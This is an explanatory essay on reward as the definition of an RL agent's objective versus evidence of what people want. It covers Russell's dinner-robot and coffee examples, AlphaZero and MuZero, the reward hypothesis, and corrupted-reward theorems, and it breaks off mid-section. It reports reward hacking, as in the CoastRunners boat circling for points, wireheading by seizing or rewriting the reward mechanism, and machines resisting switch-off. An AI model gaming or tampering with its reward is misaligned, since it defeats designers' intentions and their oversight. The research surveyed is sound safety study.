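# Can a reinforcement learning agent know its true objective? Reward as definition and reward as evidence

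## What the dispute is about: the reward signal and what people want

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a number called reward. The program tries different actions without being told which to take, and a learning rule makes the actions that lead to more reward more likely next time. Engineers have trained board-game players, robot arms and chat assistants this way.

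Researchers disagree about how the reward signal relates to an agent's objective. On one view, reward as definition, the objective is whatever the signal rewards, and the agent has nothing further to know about it. On the other, reward as evidence, the objective is what people want, and the signal is only evidence of it. The difference matters when the signal doesn't match what people want, because an agent built on reward as definition then has no reason to stop and ask them.

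### A robot that cooks dinner

Suppose a household robot has to feed two children while its owners work late. The robot's decision-making program is the agent, and everything outside that program is the environment. The environment includes the kitchen, the children, the cat, and the robot's own motors and battery, because Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, define the environment as anything the agent cannot change at will.

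Every ten minutes, say, the agent receives a description of the situation, called the state, which includes what the fridge holds, how long the children have waited, and how much charge is left. It then picks an action according to its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. One step later, the environment returns a new state and a single number, the reward signal. The reward function is the rule that computes this number from what happens. Suppose the owners have written a simple one that gives −1 for every ten minutes the children wait, +10 when they eat a hot dinner, and 0 for everything else.

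Let r̃ stand for the number received. The usual mathematical model of all this, a Markov decision process, consists of a set of states, a set of actions and one function,

p(s′, r̃ | s, a),

which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ and pays r̃. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to include whatever in the past still matters. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards to come, r̃₁ + γr̃₂ + γ²r̃₃ and so on, where the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Since dinner ends the robot's evening, γ can be 1 here and the return is a plain sum.

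In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) describes a robot that notices the cat when the fridge is empty. The robot understands the cat's nutritional value but not its sentimental value. If we score his example with the owners' reward function, cooking the cat, which takes twenty minutes, returns −1 − 1 + 10 = 8, and ordering groceries, which takes an hour, returns −6 + 10 = 4. A policy that maximizes expected return therefore cooks the cat, and this is the right answer by the reward function as written.

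### Who deals with the gap

Sutton and Barto state the reward-as-definition view plainly. "A reward signal defines the goal of a reinforcement learning problem", they write in their opening chapter, and the agent's "sole objective is to maximize the total reward it receives". They also propose the reward hypothesis, which holds that all talk of goals and purposes amounts to maximizing such a sum. The formula above fits this view because it treats the reward, like the next state, as something the environment produces, and it has no term for what the owners intended.

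Their third chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, adds that the reward computation lies outside the agent "because it defines the task facing the agent". This limits the agent's control over the reward but not its knowledge of it. An agent may know exactly how its reward is computed and still find the task hard, just as a person may know how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it.

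Sutton and Barto still care whether the reward matches what people want. In the same chapter they call it critical that rewards "truly indicate what we want accomplished", and they warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might capture them and lose the game. They describe the signal as "your way of communicating to the agent what you want achieved", which sounds close to the rival view but is advice for the designer. If the dinner robot cooks the cat, its owners wrote the wrong reward function and should write a better one. The agent's own reasoning plays no part in correcting the mistake, because the reward function they wrote defines the agent's objective.

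Russell wants the agent to share that work. The usual approach, which he calls the standard model, is to build a machine that optimizes, give it an objective and let it run. He traces the worry about this approach to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had seen a checkers program learn to outplay the man who wrote it. In 1960 Wiener warned that people had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire. Russell argues that the standard model worked well enough while machines were stupid and could affect little, because an owner who had put in the wrong objective could usually switch the machine off and try again. A more capable machine would pursue the wrong objective further and would have reason to resist being switched off.

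His later essay, *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), directs the complaint at systems with a "fixed, known objective", arguing that people cannot specify their objectives completely and correctly. Much of the argument depends on the word "known", because a machine that is certain of its objective can learn nothing more about it from what people do, even when someone jumps up and down shouting "stop".

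In place of the standard model Russell offers three principles, which he means as a guide for researchers and not as laws to program into a machine:

- The machine's "only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences". Preferences here cover everything a person might care about, however far in the future.
- The machine starts out "initially uncertain about what those preferences are". This is why it would ask permission and accept correction.
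- Its information about them comes, in the end, from "human behavior", by which Russell means people's choices.

Russell had applied the same thinking to reinforcement learning two years before the book, in the slides of a talk (Russell (2017), in *Provably Beneficial AI*). He wrote that the field's mathematical framework is wrong because "reward signals are not actual rewards", and that a reward signal is a human action that carries information about the true reward. In the book he puts the distinction more mildly, writing that the signal "reports on (rather than constitutes) reward accumulation". The distinction appeals to him partly because it removes the motive for wireheading, which means earning high reward by interfering with how reward is computed or delivered. An agent that wants the signal itself gains by seizing the mechanism, but if it wants what the signal reports on, seizing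 the mechanism only deprives it of a source of information.

### Constitutive and evidential readings

The reward signal can be interpreted in two ways. On the constitutive interpretation, doing well means receiving reward. On the evidential interpretation, the reward is an observation that provides evidence of how well the agent is doing, as a thermometer reading provides evidence of the temperature.

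Let R̃ be the observed reward function, which produces the signal r̃, and let R be the true reward function, which scores every outcome as the people concerned would. R̃ is a proxy reward when a designer uses it in place of an R that it only partly matches. On the evidential reading, the agent has probabilities over possible objectives instead of R itself. Its prior, P(R), gives those probabilities before it sees any evidence, and its posterior, P(R | D), gives them after it has seen data D. The data may be reward signals, instructions or things that people do. The constitutive reading sets R equal to R̃, so it doesn't need these probabilities.

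Standard reinforcement learning then becomes a special case of the evidential reading, in which the signal is accurate and the agent knows it is. If the signal is accurate but the agent doubts it, the robot wastes time checking on dinners that nobody minds. If the signal is inaccurate but the agent is sure of it, the robot cooks the cat, just as a robot that treats reward as the definition of its objective would, even if its designers believed they were building one that treats reward as evidence.

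Suppose the dinner robot assigns probability q to the family loving the cat, in which case cooking it lowers the return by 1,000, and probability 1 − q to the reward function being right as it stands. Cooking the cat then has an expected return of 8 − 1,000q, while getting groceries returns 4 either way. Getting groceries has the higher expected return whenever q exceeds 0.004, or one chance in 250.

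The robot could also spend ten minutes phoning the owners. Assuming they answer truthfully, it would then get 7 if they do not mind about the cat and 3 if they do, an average of 7 − 4q. Phoning is the best choice for any q between about 0.001 and 0.75. At q = 0.1, the expected values are −92 for the cat, 4 for the groceries and 6.6 for phoning.

With the phone line dead, the best the robot can do is maximize the average of the two possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities, as if that average were a fixed objective. Russell makes the general point in his slides that uncertainty about objectives is irrelevant in a standard decision problem unless the environment can provide further information about them. Treating reward as evidence protects people only against mistakes that the agent considers possible. If the robot's prior puts q below 0.001, for example, it cooks the cat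 without phoning.

How much an agent can learn from a piece of evidence depends on why someone produced it. In an example from *Human Compatible*, a woman named Harriet stops at a gas station in the desert and sends her robot for coffee. The gas station has none, and the nearest cup is two hundred miles away. A literal-minded robot sets off and comes back ten days later. Russell wants the robot to infer that Harriet believed there was coffee nearby at a price she would pay, and to report back when it finds she was wrong. One can read the owners' reward function in the same way, since whoever assigned +10 to a hot dinner presumably assumed there would be food in the fridge.

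All this assumes that R exists. Patrick Butlin, in the conference poster *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, doubts that it does. People may have no unique reward function, and if reinforcement learning is a poor model of how humans value and choose, they may have none at all. Russell concedes that talk of preferences is an idealization and that real people depart from it, partly because their preferences change between childhood and adulthood. He defends the idea by tying preferences to choices. He argues that someone who watched two sufficiently detailed films of possible future lives could say which they preferred, or that they did not care, and that it is probably meaningless to ascribe a preference that would make no difference to any choice, actual or hypothetical. This gives R a definite meaning for people whose choices are consistent, but Butlin's doubt stands for everyone else. In their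 case, reward as definition has the advantage that R̃ at least exists, in code that anyone can inspect.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People arguing about reward often conflate three questions that need different kinds of answers: what the objective is, whether the agent can learn what it is, and whether a trained agent would pursue it.

The robot's objective depends on what one decides to count as success, and no measurement of the robot will settle that. Sutton and Barto judge success by the reward the robot receives, while Russell judges it by whether people's preferences are satisfied.

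Whether the agent can find out its objective depends on the data. Suppose the robot has worked a hundred evenings with a full fridge. It would have received the same rewards whether or not the family loved the cat, so the odds between those two hypotheses are the same as on the day it arrived. More such evenings would not change them, but a phone call might. The question is simpler on the constitutive reading, because the agent either already knows the reward function or can learn from experience what gets rewarded.

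Whether a trained agent would pursue the objective depends on what it learned in training. Sutton and Barto write that the reward signal is the main basis for altering the policy, but that the policy alone determines behavior. Most of their methods choose actions using learned estimates of future reward. So at dinner time the robot acts on what it learned from past rewards, which may fit the reward function badly in a situation that never came up in training.

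Variants of the robot example show that the answers can combine freely. If the robot enters a cooking contest with a published scoring rule, its objective is the score by definition. It may have the rule in memory and still go to the fridge at six o'clock, because doing so was always rewarded at home, even though the contest ingredients are on the table. Back home, suppose that the objective is what the family wants and that the robot has no information about the cat. If training has left it with a fixed habit of cooking only what comes from the fridge or the grocer, it won't cook the cat, and it will have served an objective that it never found out. Alternatively, the robot might read the family's messages and predict with near certainty that they would be horrified if it cooked the cat. It will still do so if its policy ranks actions by R̃.

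Some writers think that what a trained agent pursues normally differs from the reward. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* argues that an agent which plans ahead generally has a goal, but that this goal is generally not to maximize the reward signal. Rohin Shah, reviewing *Human Compatible* for an AI safety newsletter, agreed with much of the book but objected to its suggestion that, at least for one human and one robot, the right objective would be enough. Learned systems may also have an inner alignment problem, in which the trained system aims at something other than the objective used to train it.

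Russell writes that it is an oversimplification to credit AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, with the purpose of winning. When it calculates that its opponent has a winning strategy, it picks moves more or less at random instead of setting traps. AlphaGo is the product of an imperfect training process in which winning was the reward. Russell concludes that discussions that start by supposing a robot has some purpose are useful for intuition but "cannot lead to theorems about real machines".

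## Go and chess: when the rules of the game fix the score

Reward as definition is most convincing in board games. The rules of Go define winning, and there is no further goal behind them that a designer could fail to include in the reward. The dinner robot's owners, by contrast, could hate an evening that their reward function scored highly, because the function left out some of their wishes.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. At the end of each game, the program applies the rules to the final position to get a result z of −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. A neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and a value v, its estimate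 of z. Before each move in training, a search uses the network to run 800 simulations of how play might continue. Training reduces the squared error (z − v)² and shifts the move probabilities towards the moves the search favored. Nobody told the program that a queen is worth more than a pawn. After nine hours of training on chess, it played 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, and lost none.

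The same method works when the rules change. For *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), researchers trained the program on altered versions of chess, which it learned without prior knowledge of any of them. A program that learns a variant is playing a different game rather than getting chess wrong, and the new rules determine what counts as playing well.

AlphaZero's reward function followed the rules of the game almost exactly, but its engineers had to decide a few details that the rules don't specify. They called a training game of chess a draw once it passed a maximum length, so a program that was winning too slowly got 0. They also cut off long Go games and scored them with the Tromp-Taylor rules, a version of Go scoring that a computer can apply to any position.

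### Having the formula and receiving the numbers

AlphaZero knows the score in the sense that it has the formula. Its search uses the rules to work out the position after each move, to tell when a game has ended, and to score any finished game it reaches. The formula applies only to finished games, so AlphaZero still needed 44 million games of chess to learn v, its estimate of the expected result from a given position.

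DeepMind's later program MuZero isn't given the formula. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) explain in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* that it receives the position on the board, the legal moves there and, at the end, the result. It learns from these to turn a position into a list of numbers, called a hidden state. It predicts good moves and the eventual result from any hidden state. Given a possible move as well, it predicts the reward and the next hidden state. MuZero searches through these hidden states, whereas AlphaZero searched through positions. The hidden states needn't resemble a board, since training corrects only the predicted rewards, results and moves. The search can continue past checkmate because it doesn't treat the end of a game specially. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go.

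MuZero did this without recovering the rules. According to *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), the learned model is generally not accurate enough to judge how well a policy would do, and it gets worse the more that policy differs from the one that collected the data. What an agent learns about its reward function from receiving rewards is therefore reliable mainly for the kind of play it has already tried, whereas the formula covers every position, including those no sensible player would reach.

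MuZero, though, is uncertain only about what the reward signal will be, and more games reduce that uncertainty. Neither program represents the possibility that people wanted it to lose, so no number of games could serve as evidence for or against that possibility.

### Why the scorer belongs to the environment

AlphaZero's scoring code runs alongside the program, and the search calls it constantly. Sutton and Barto would still put it in the environment, since no chess move changes how the code scores checkmate. Physical location doesn't matter, since *Finite Markov Decision Processes* also counts an animal's rewards as external, even though they presumably arise inside its body.

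An agent that could write its own score could give itself +1 in a lost position, so it wouldn't need to learn to play well. Knowing the scoring rule doesn't cause this problem. AlphaZero has the complete rule, but it can't tamper with the score in chess because all it can do is move pieces. An agent that can run commands on a computer might be able to change its score directly.

### When preferences add up to a reward

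Most of what people want doesn't come with a rulebook. According to Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis, a reward could always stand in for one. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which goals this is true of. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions, and between gambles that lead to one history or another. A reward function that reproduces the preferences exists if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

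- **Completeness.** Given any two gambles, you prefer one or are indifferent. You can't decline to compare them.
- **Transitivity.** If you like A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, you like A at least as much as C.
- **Independence.** If you prefer an apple to a banana, you also prefer a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails, however the coins are weighted.
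- **Continuity.** If you rank the apple above the banana and the banana above the chocolate, some weighting of a coin that pays apple or chocolate is exactly as good to you as a certain banana.
- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the gap between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step. If γ(t) is 1 and two histories are equally likely, you don't care which of them the extra step delays.

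The first four are the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They guarantee a utility function u that ranks gambles by their average utility. One could already call the change in u at each step a reward, but computing it might take a complete memory of everything that had happened. The fifth axiom removes the need for memory, because it gives

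u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where t·h is the history h with the step t in front. Applying the equation again to h, and so on to the end, produces a discounted sum of rewards that each depend on a single step.

The rules of chess rank a win above a draw and a draw above a loss. Continuity also requires some gamble between winning and losing to be worth exactly as much as a certain draw, but the rules don't fix the odds of that gamble. AlphaZero scores a draw as 0, which makes it worth the same as an even chance of winning or losing. A player who needs only a draw to win the match would value it as highly as a win. A league that gives three points for a win and one for a draw makes a draw worth a one-in-three chance of a win. Go is a cleaner example of a game whose rules fix the score, because it has only two results as AlphaZero plays it, so any numbers that put winning above losing lead to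 the same best play.

The preferences in the theorem may belong to the agent or to its designer. If they are the agent's, which Bowling and colleagues call subjective goals, the histories are its own and it can compute the reward from what it observes. If they are the designer's, which they call objective goals, the histories are what the designer observes. The designer may see more than the agent does, and the reward it sends reflects that extra information. An agent with a designer's goal may therefore, like MuZero, receive rewards without the formula for them, and may also lack the observations it would need to work the formula out.

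The theorem proves that a suitable reward function exists, but it doesn't tell the designer what that function is. Suppose the family's preferences about their evenings satisfy all five axioms. Then some reward function ranks every evening as they would, and it presumably includes an enormous penalty for cooking the cat. The theorem holds even though the owners wrote a different function. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for building the right one, but it takes the preferences as its input. To supply them, the owners would have to foresee that the cat might be cooked and decide what chance of losing it they would accept to have dinner forty minutes sooner.

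In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) argue that a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself. They treat rewards as a notation for preferences between ways of behaving, so two reward functions that produce the same ordering mean the same thing. This is hard to reconcile with a strict version of reward as definition, because a designer can use a notation correctly and still write down something they didn't mean. The argument shows where such a mistake could be, but it doesn't give the agent any reason to doubt its reward.

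### Wishes that no reward function captures

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) had already found tasks that Markov rewards can't express. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, a designer has a task in mind and writes a reward for an agent to maximize. The paper considers only Markov rewards, which depend on the present step and not on what came before it. The designer might think of the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths the agent could take. Each of these three types includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

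Their smallest examples have two states and two actions, a and b. In one, Alice wants Bob to take a different action in each state and doesn't mind which goes where. To see the difficulty, suppose Bob alternates between the states whatever he does, so that his return is a part earned in state 1 plus a part earned in state 2. Write V(ab) for the return from taking a in state 1 and b in state 2. Then

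V(ab) + V(ba) = V(aa) + V(bb),

because both sides contain the same four parts. If ab and ba both earn the maximum, aa and bb must earn it too, and Bob has no reason to avoid them. The same thing goes wrong if Alice wants Bob to pick any direction on a grid and keep to it, and the state records only where he is.

Alice can often solve this problem by changing what the state records. If the state also includes Bob's last move, she can reward him for repeating it. Chess programmers face the same problem, because a game is drawn when a position occurs for the third time and the board doesn't show how often a position has occurred. AlphaZero's input therefore includes a repetition count. MuZero's input includes the last 100 positions in chess, compared with eight in Go, so that it can predict draws.

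Such tasks aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting rewards could express only some of them. They also give fast algorithms that either find a reward function for a task or report that there is none. But a task can have a reward function in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them, so Alice has to know where Bob will be working.

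A preference for random behavior is harder to express as a reward. A good rock-paper-scissors player is unpredictable, yet *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that no Markov reward makes equal probabilities the only best policy. Extra memory wouldn't help, because the expected return from a mixture of choices is an average of their individual returns, which is never higher than the best of them.

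A Markov reward may also fail to capture a designer's attitude to risk. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses whether to add 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5, but the total varies. A designer who dislikes variation enough will prefer the agent to choose the opposite of the first number, which always gives a total of 1. The agent then has to remember the first number, so its reward can't be Markov unless the state includes that number.

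Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, list the reward hypothesis as one of three assumptions that the field accepts too easily. The other two are that research should focus on environments more than agents, and that learning is a search for a solution and can stop once it is found. They object in particular to completeness. Someone may be unable to rank happiness against justice, or a walk on the beach against breakfast. This is different from finding them equally good, but a reward function forces a ranking anyway. They reject the other two assumptions outright, but for the reward hypothesis they ask only that designers know what they are giving up and consider other ways of stating goals, such as constraints or logical formulas.

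### Why a limited agent may need a different reward

Even a designer who has the right reward function may do better by giving the agent a different one. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) separate the measure of an agent's success, which they call fitness, from the reward it learns from. The best reward function is then the one that leads to the highest average fitness, given how the agent learns and the environments it will meet.

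In one of Singh and colleagues' simulations, an agent lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Only eating adds to its fitness, but it can't eat while thirsty, and after a drink it becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 at each step. They tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps, and many did better than the best one based only on whether the agent had eaten. The best one overall gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty, so it encouraged drinking even though water adds no fitness. When the reward for not being thirsty was too large, the agent didn't eat often enough.

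Sutton and Barto warn against this failure when they advise rewarding a chess program only for winning. The two positions (Barto helped write both) are compatible, because a reward for a subgoal can help an agent that would otherwise learn too slowly, but only in the right amount.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, measured how large the effect can be. Their simulated bird searches three corridors for a worm, and each time it eats one, another appears in a different corridor. The designer wants it to eat as many as possible. In one experiment the bird can't see a worm until it reaches the same square, and it doesn't remember where it has looked. With a reward of 1 per worm, it ate about nine worms per million steps, while a bird that moved at random ate about 6,000. With a large added bonus for actions it hadn't taken recently, it ate about 74,500.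 A bird that kept track of where it had looked ate about 115,300.

A bird with exactly the designer's objective did far worse than one that moved at random, presumably because random movement kept the second bird searching. The advantage of a substitute reward depends on the bird's limits. In another experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. Once it could plan eight steps, enough to reach a worm from anywhere, no substitute did better than the designer's own reward.

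These results also suggest that inferring a designer's objective from a reward function can be unreliable. Someone who saw only the reward function for the hungry and thirsty agent might well conclude that its designer cared about water.

### Is reward enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that we can understand intelligence, along with abilities such as perception, language and social skill, as serving the maximization of reward. One of its examples is Go, where researchers had studied openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems, each with its own objective, before AlphaZero learned all of them from a reward that stays at 0 until the last move. The paper argues that in a rich enough environment, maximizing even a simple reward would require a wide range of abilities. An agent that earned +1 for every round pebble it collected might have to understand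 tides, persuade people to help it and eventually build a corporation.

They distinguish their hypothesis from the reward hypothesis, which concerns whether a reward can express any given goal. Theirs concerns what an agent becomes able to do while pursuing a goal. The tasks that Alice can't express to Bob therefore don't refute their hypothesis, although they limit what people could use such an agent for.

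The reply *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes the assumption that reward should be a single number. Silver and colleagues had written that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk, and they regarded methods that keep several objectives separate as solutions to special cases. The reply treats the single number as the special case, and on the face of it this is right, since a single number is a list with one entry.

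Whether an objective needs more than one number depends on whether the designer's preferences satisfy the five axioms. Bowling and colleagues discuss a self-driving taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. If its designer can say how much punctuality is worth a given loss of safety, and satisfies the other axioms too, one number is enough. A designer who thinks no amount of punctuality makes up for any loss of safety violates the continuity axiom, and needs more than one number to express that preference.

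Neither side of this exchange addresses whether the reward is the one people wanted. Silver and colleagues suggest that people could supply the reward themselves, for instance with a thumbs-up, when their goal is hard to put into words. In 2025, Silver and Sutton proposed letting users adjust rewards that come from the world. But if almost any reward can produce intelligence, an agent's skill is no evidence that its designer chose the right one. The pebble collector would be just as capable if its designer had meant to ask for shells. This doesn't matter in Go, where playing well is all the designer wanted, but it would matter for a racing boat whose score came from something other than the race.

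## The boat race: when the score and the intention differ

In 2016 the AI company OpenAI trained a reinforcement learning agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that most people take the goal to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. However, the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming that it would reflect how well the agent raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

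The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than it could have by completing the course normally.

The same score might have worked on a slightly different course. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the agent probably would not have learned to circle without the lagoon or with the targets placed elsewhere. Rewarding the boat for hitting targets encourages it to follow the route if the targets stay down, but can keep it circling in one place if they come back.

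### Who made the mistake

On the reward-as-definition view, the agent achieved its objective. Circling would have been excellent play in a high-score contest. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, attribute failures like the boat's to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. They even consider such behavior a good sign for someone developing algorithms, because the agent has found a new way to achieve the objective it was given.

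Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for targets as badly designed reward shaping. Reward shaping means adding rewards for subgoals, like the reward that got the hungry and thirsty agent to drink. In the game NetHack, a player wins by bringing an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon back to the surface. This happens so rarely that an agent rewarded only for winning would learn nothing, so designers usually reward the game's score. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed in the early levels, killing monsters.

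Even a small reward for a means can make an agent abandon the end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. An agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. From there it can reach a stepping stone, where the reward is −1 per step, and then a goal, which gives a large reward and sends it back to the common state. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 100 and the agent needs 100 steps on average to leave the common state. Each cycle then yields a total reward of 99 over an average of 102 steps, or nearly 1 per step.

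Now suppose the designer sets the reward for the stepping stone at 5, a twentieth of the reward for the goal. Going round earns 105 in proxy reward every 102 steps, or about 1 per step, while staying on the stepping stone earns 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that the agent will get stuck in this way if a designer mixes any fixed share of a state's value as a route to later reward into that state's reward, provided the goal's reward is large enough and the agent reaches the goal rarely enough.

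On the reward-as-evidence view, the agent was wrong to take the score literally, because the score was evidence that OpenAI wanted good racing. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) takes this view, calling reward functions "merely observations" about what the designer wants.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) rebuilds the boat race on a small grid to study how an agent could know the intended goal. The boat moves one square at a time and earns a reward of 3 whenever it enters an arrow square in the clockwise direction. A separate performance measure, hidden from the agent, counts its progress around the track. A boat that steps back and forth on one arrow earns as much reward as a boat that does laps, so the reward doesn't favor laps. Leike and colleagues admit that the task may seem unfair or impossible, but they would ideally like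 the agent to "charitably infer our intentions". To do that, the agent would need some information that distinguishes the intended behavior from the loophole.

### True reward, observed reward and corruption

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, worked out when an agent can get that information. They start from a Markov decision process in which each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1. They then add a corruption function C, which turns the true reward in each state into the observed reward:

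R̃(s) = C_s(R(s)).

In most states C_s leaves the true reward unchanged. In the lagoon, the true reward for circling is 0 because the boat makes no progress, but C_s turns this 0 into a high number. The whole model is called a corrupt reward Markov decision process. "Corrupt" covers a badly chosen score, a faulty sensor and an agent that has seized control of its own reward, because in each case the agent observes a number that differs from the true reward.

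The agent sees its current state and the observed reward there, but never R or C. Everitt and colleagues judge it by its regret, which is how much less true reward it earns than an agent that knew the environment and the true objective from the start. Since the agent doesn't know which of many possible worlds it is in, they use its worst-case regret, the largest it could have in any of them.

### Why no policy can do well in every world

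Everitt and colleagues prove that if R could be any reward function and C any corruption function, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half as large as the worst policy's. They call this a no-free-lunch theorem. The proof pairs each world with another in which good and bad are swapped.

Take any world with true reward R and corruption C. Its mirror image has

R⁻(s) = 1 − R(s) and C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x).

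The rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, so 1 − R(s) is always an allowed reward. The observed reward in the mirror world is

C⁻_s(R⁻(s)) = C_s(1 − (1 − R(s))) = C_s(R(s)),

which is the same as in the original world. The agent therefore receives the same data in both worlds, and any given policy behaves the same way in both.

Let G be the total true reward a policy earns over t steps in the original world. A step worth R there is worth 1 − R in the mirror world, so the policy earns t − G in the mirror world.

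Now let M be the highest total that any policy could earn in the original world, and m the lowest. The policy that earns m there is the best one in the mirror world, where it earns t − m. The regret of our own policy is therefore

- M − G in the original world, and
- (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world.

These add up to M − m for every policy, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. The worst policy in the original world earns m where it could have earned M, so its regret is M − m. Applying the argument to the world where M − m is largest proves the theorem.

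We can scale the boat's score so that circling scores 1 per step and racing scores 0.83. In one world, the true reward is 1 for racing and 0 for circling, and in a second world these values are swapped. The boat observes the same scores in both. If it always races, it has no regret in the first world and the largest possible regret in the second. If it chooses between racing and circling by tossing a coin, it gets half the available true reward on average in either world, and no policy can guarantee more.

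Everitt and colleagues do not find the result surprising, because if every corruption function is possible, the observed reward has no connection with the true one. The theorem is also about the worst case. An agent could do well on average if its prior, like most people's, made the mirror world very unlikely, but the agent can't get that prior from the reward signal.

### An agent that treats reward as evidence can still fail

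Everitt and colleagues next make the agent's problem much easier by assuming three things:

- Some states are safe, which means that the observed reward there is always correct. Of the other n states, which they call risky, at most q are corrupt.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, and can stay in any state it likes.
- Good states are common. At least half of the risky states have a true reward of 1/2 or more, at least three quarters have 1/4 or more, and so on.

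Everitt and colleagues compare two agents. One treats reward as definition and maximizes expected observed reward, while the other treats reward as evidence and maximizes expected true reward. They prove that for some sets of worlds that satisfy all three assumptions, both agents have a worst-case long-run average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, which is nearly the maximum of 1 when there are many risky states.

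Suppose there are six risky states with observed rewards of 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1, and at most two of them are corrupt. The agent visits them all, decides that state 6 probably has the highest true reward, and stays there. But states 6 and 1 might be the corrupt ones, with true rewards of 1/6 and 1 respectively. The agent would then earn 1/6 per step when it could have earned 1, so its regret would be 5/6.

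Preferring another state would not help, because whichever state the agent prefers, there is a possible world with the same observed rewards in which that state is worth 1/6 and some other state is worth 1. The only exceptions are unusual priors under which no state ever ranks strictly above the others. Choosing a safe state would not help either, because in the proof all safe states give the lowest reward.

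Staying in state 6 for longer doesn't help the agent detect its mistake, because it observes the same reward each time. Similarly, a hundred evenings with a full fridge gave the dinner robot no information about the cat. Everitt and colleagues conclude that using reward as evidence is "no magic bullet".

The two approaches still aren't equally good, because the agent that treats reward as evidence has the highest expected true reward according to its own prior. If that prior is sensible, the agent should usually do well, but this isn't guaranteed. To avoid the lagoon, it would need some reason to distrust the points there more than those elsewhere.

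### Optimizing less

An agent can limit its losses without learning anything more about the true reward. Everitt and colleagues consider a quantilising agent, an idea from Jessica Taylor. It visits every state and then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.4 in the six-state example, it would choose among states 3 to 6. If state 6 is really worth 1/6, it would earn about 0.54 per step on average instead of 0.17.

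Its worst-case regret is small if corrupt states are rare. Under the same assumptions, if at most one state in a thousand is corrupt, a well-chosen threshold keeps the average regret below about 0.06. Everitt and colleagues speculate that this would have worked for the boat. Circling scored only about 20 percent more than winning, so the agent could have given up roughly that much of its score and chosen at random from many winning policies.

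"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" reports a test of quantilisation on a small grid. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and up to four goal tiles were worth 0.9 each. With four goal tiles, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, averaged an observed reward of 0.92 but a true reward of 0.01. A quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.8 observed almost the same reward, but its true reward averaged 0.77. With only one goal tile, its true reward fell to 0.05. The method depends on good options outnumbering corrupt ones, and the agent never learns which options are corrupt.

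### Checking a reward from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If the reward in the lagoon is too high, the boat observes only the inflated number and has nothing to compare it with. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider decoupled feedback, in which an agent in one state can learn about the reward of another. For example, a supervisor in the laboratory might evaluate something the agent did elsewhere, or the agent might read a story about a situation it isn't in.

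They assume that corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives the information. If the agent is in a corrupt state, what it learns about any state may be wrong; otherwise, it is correct.

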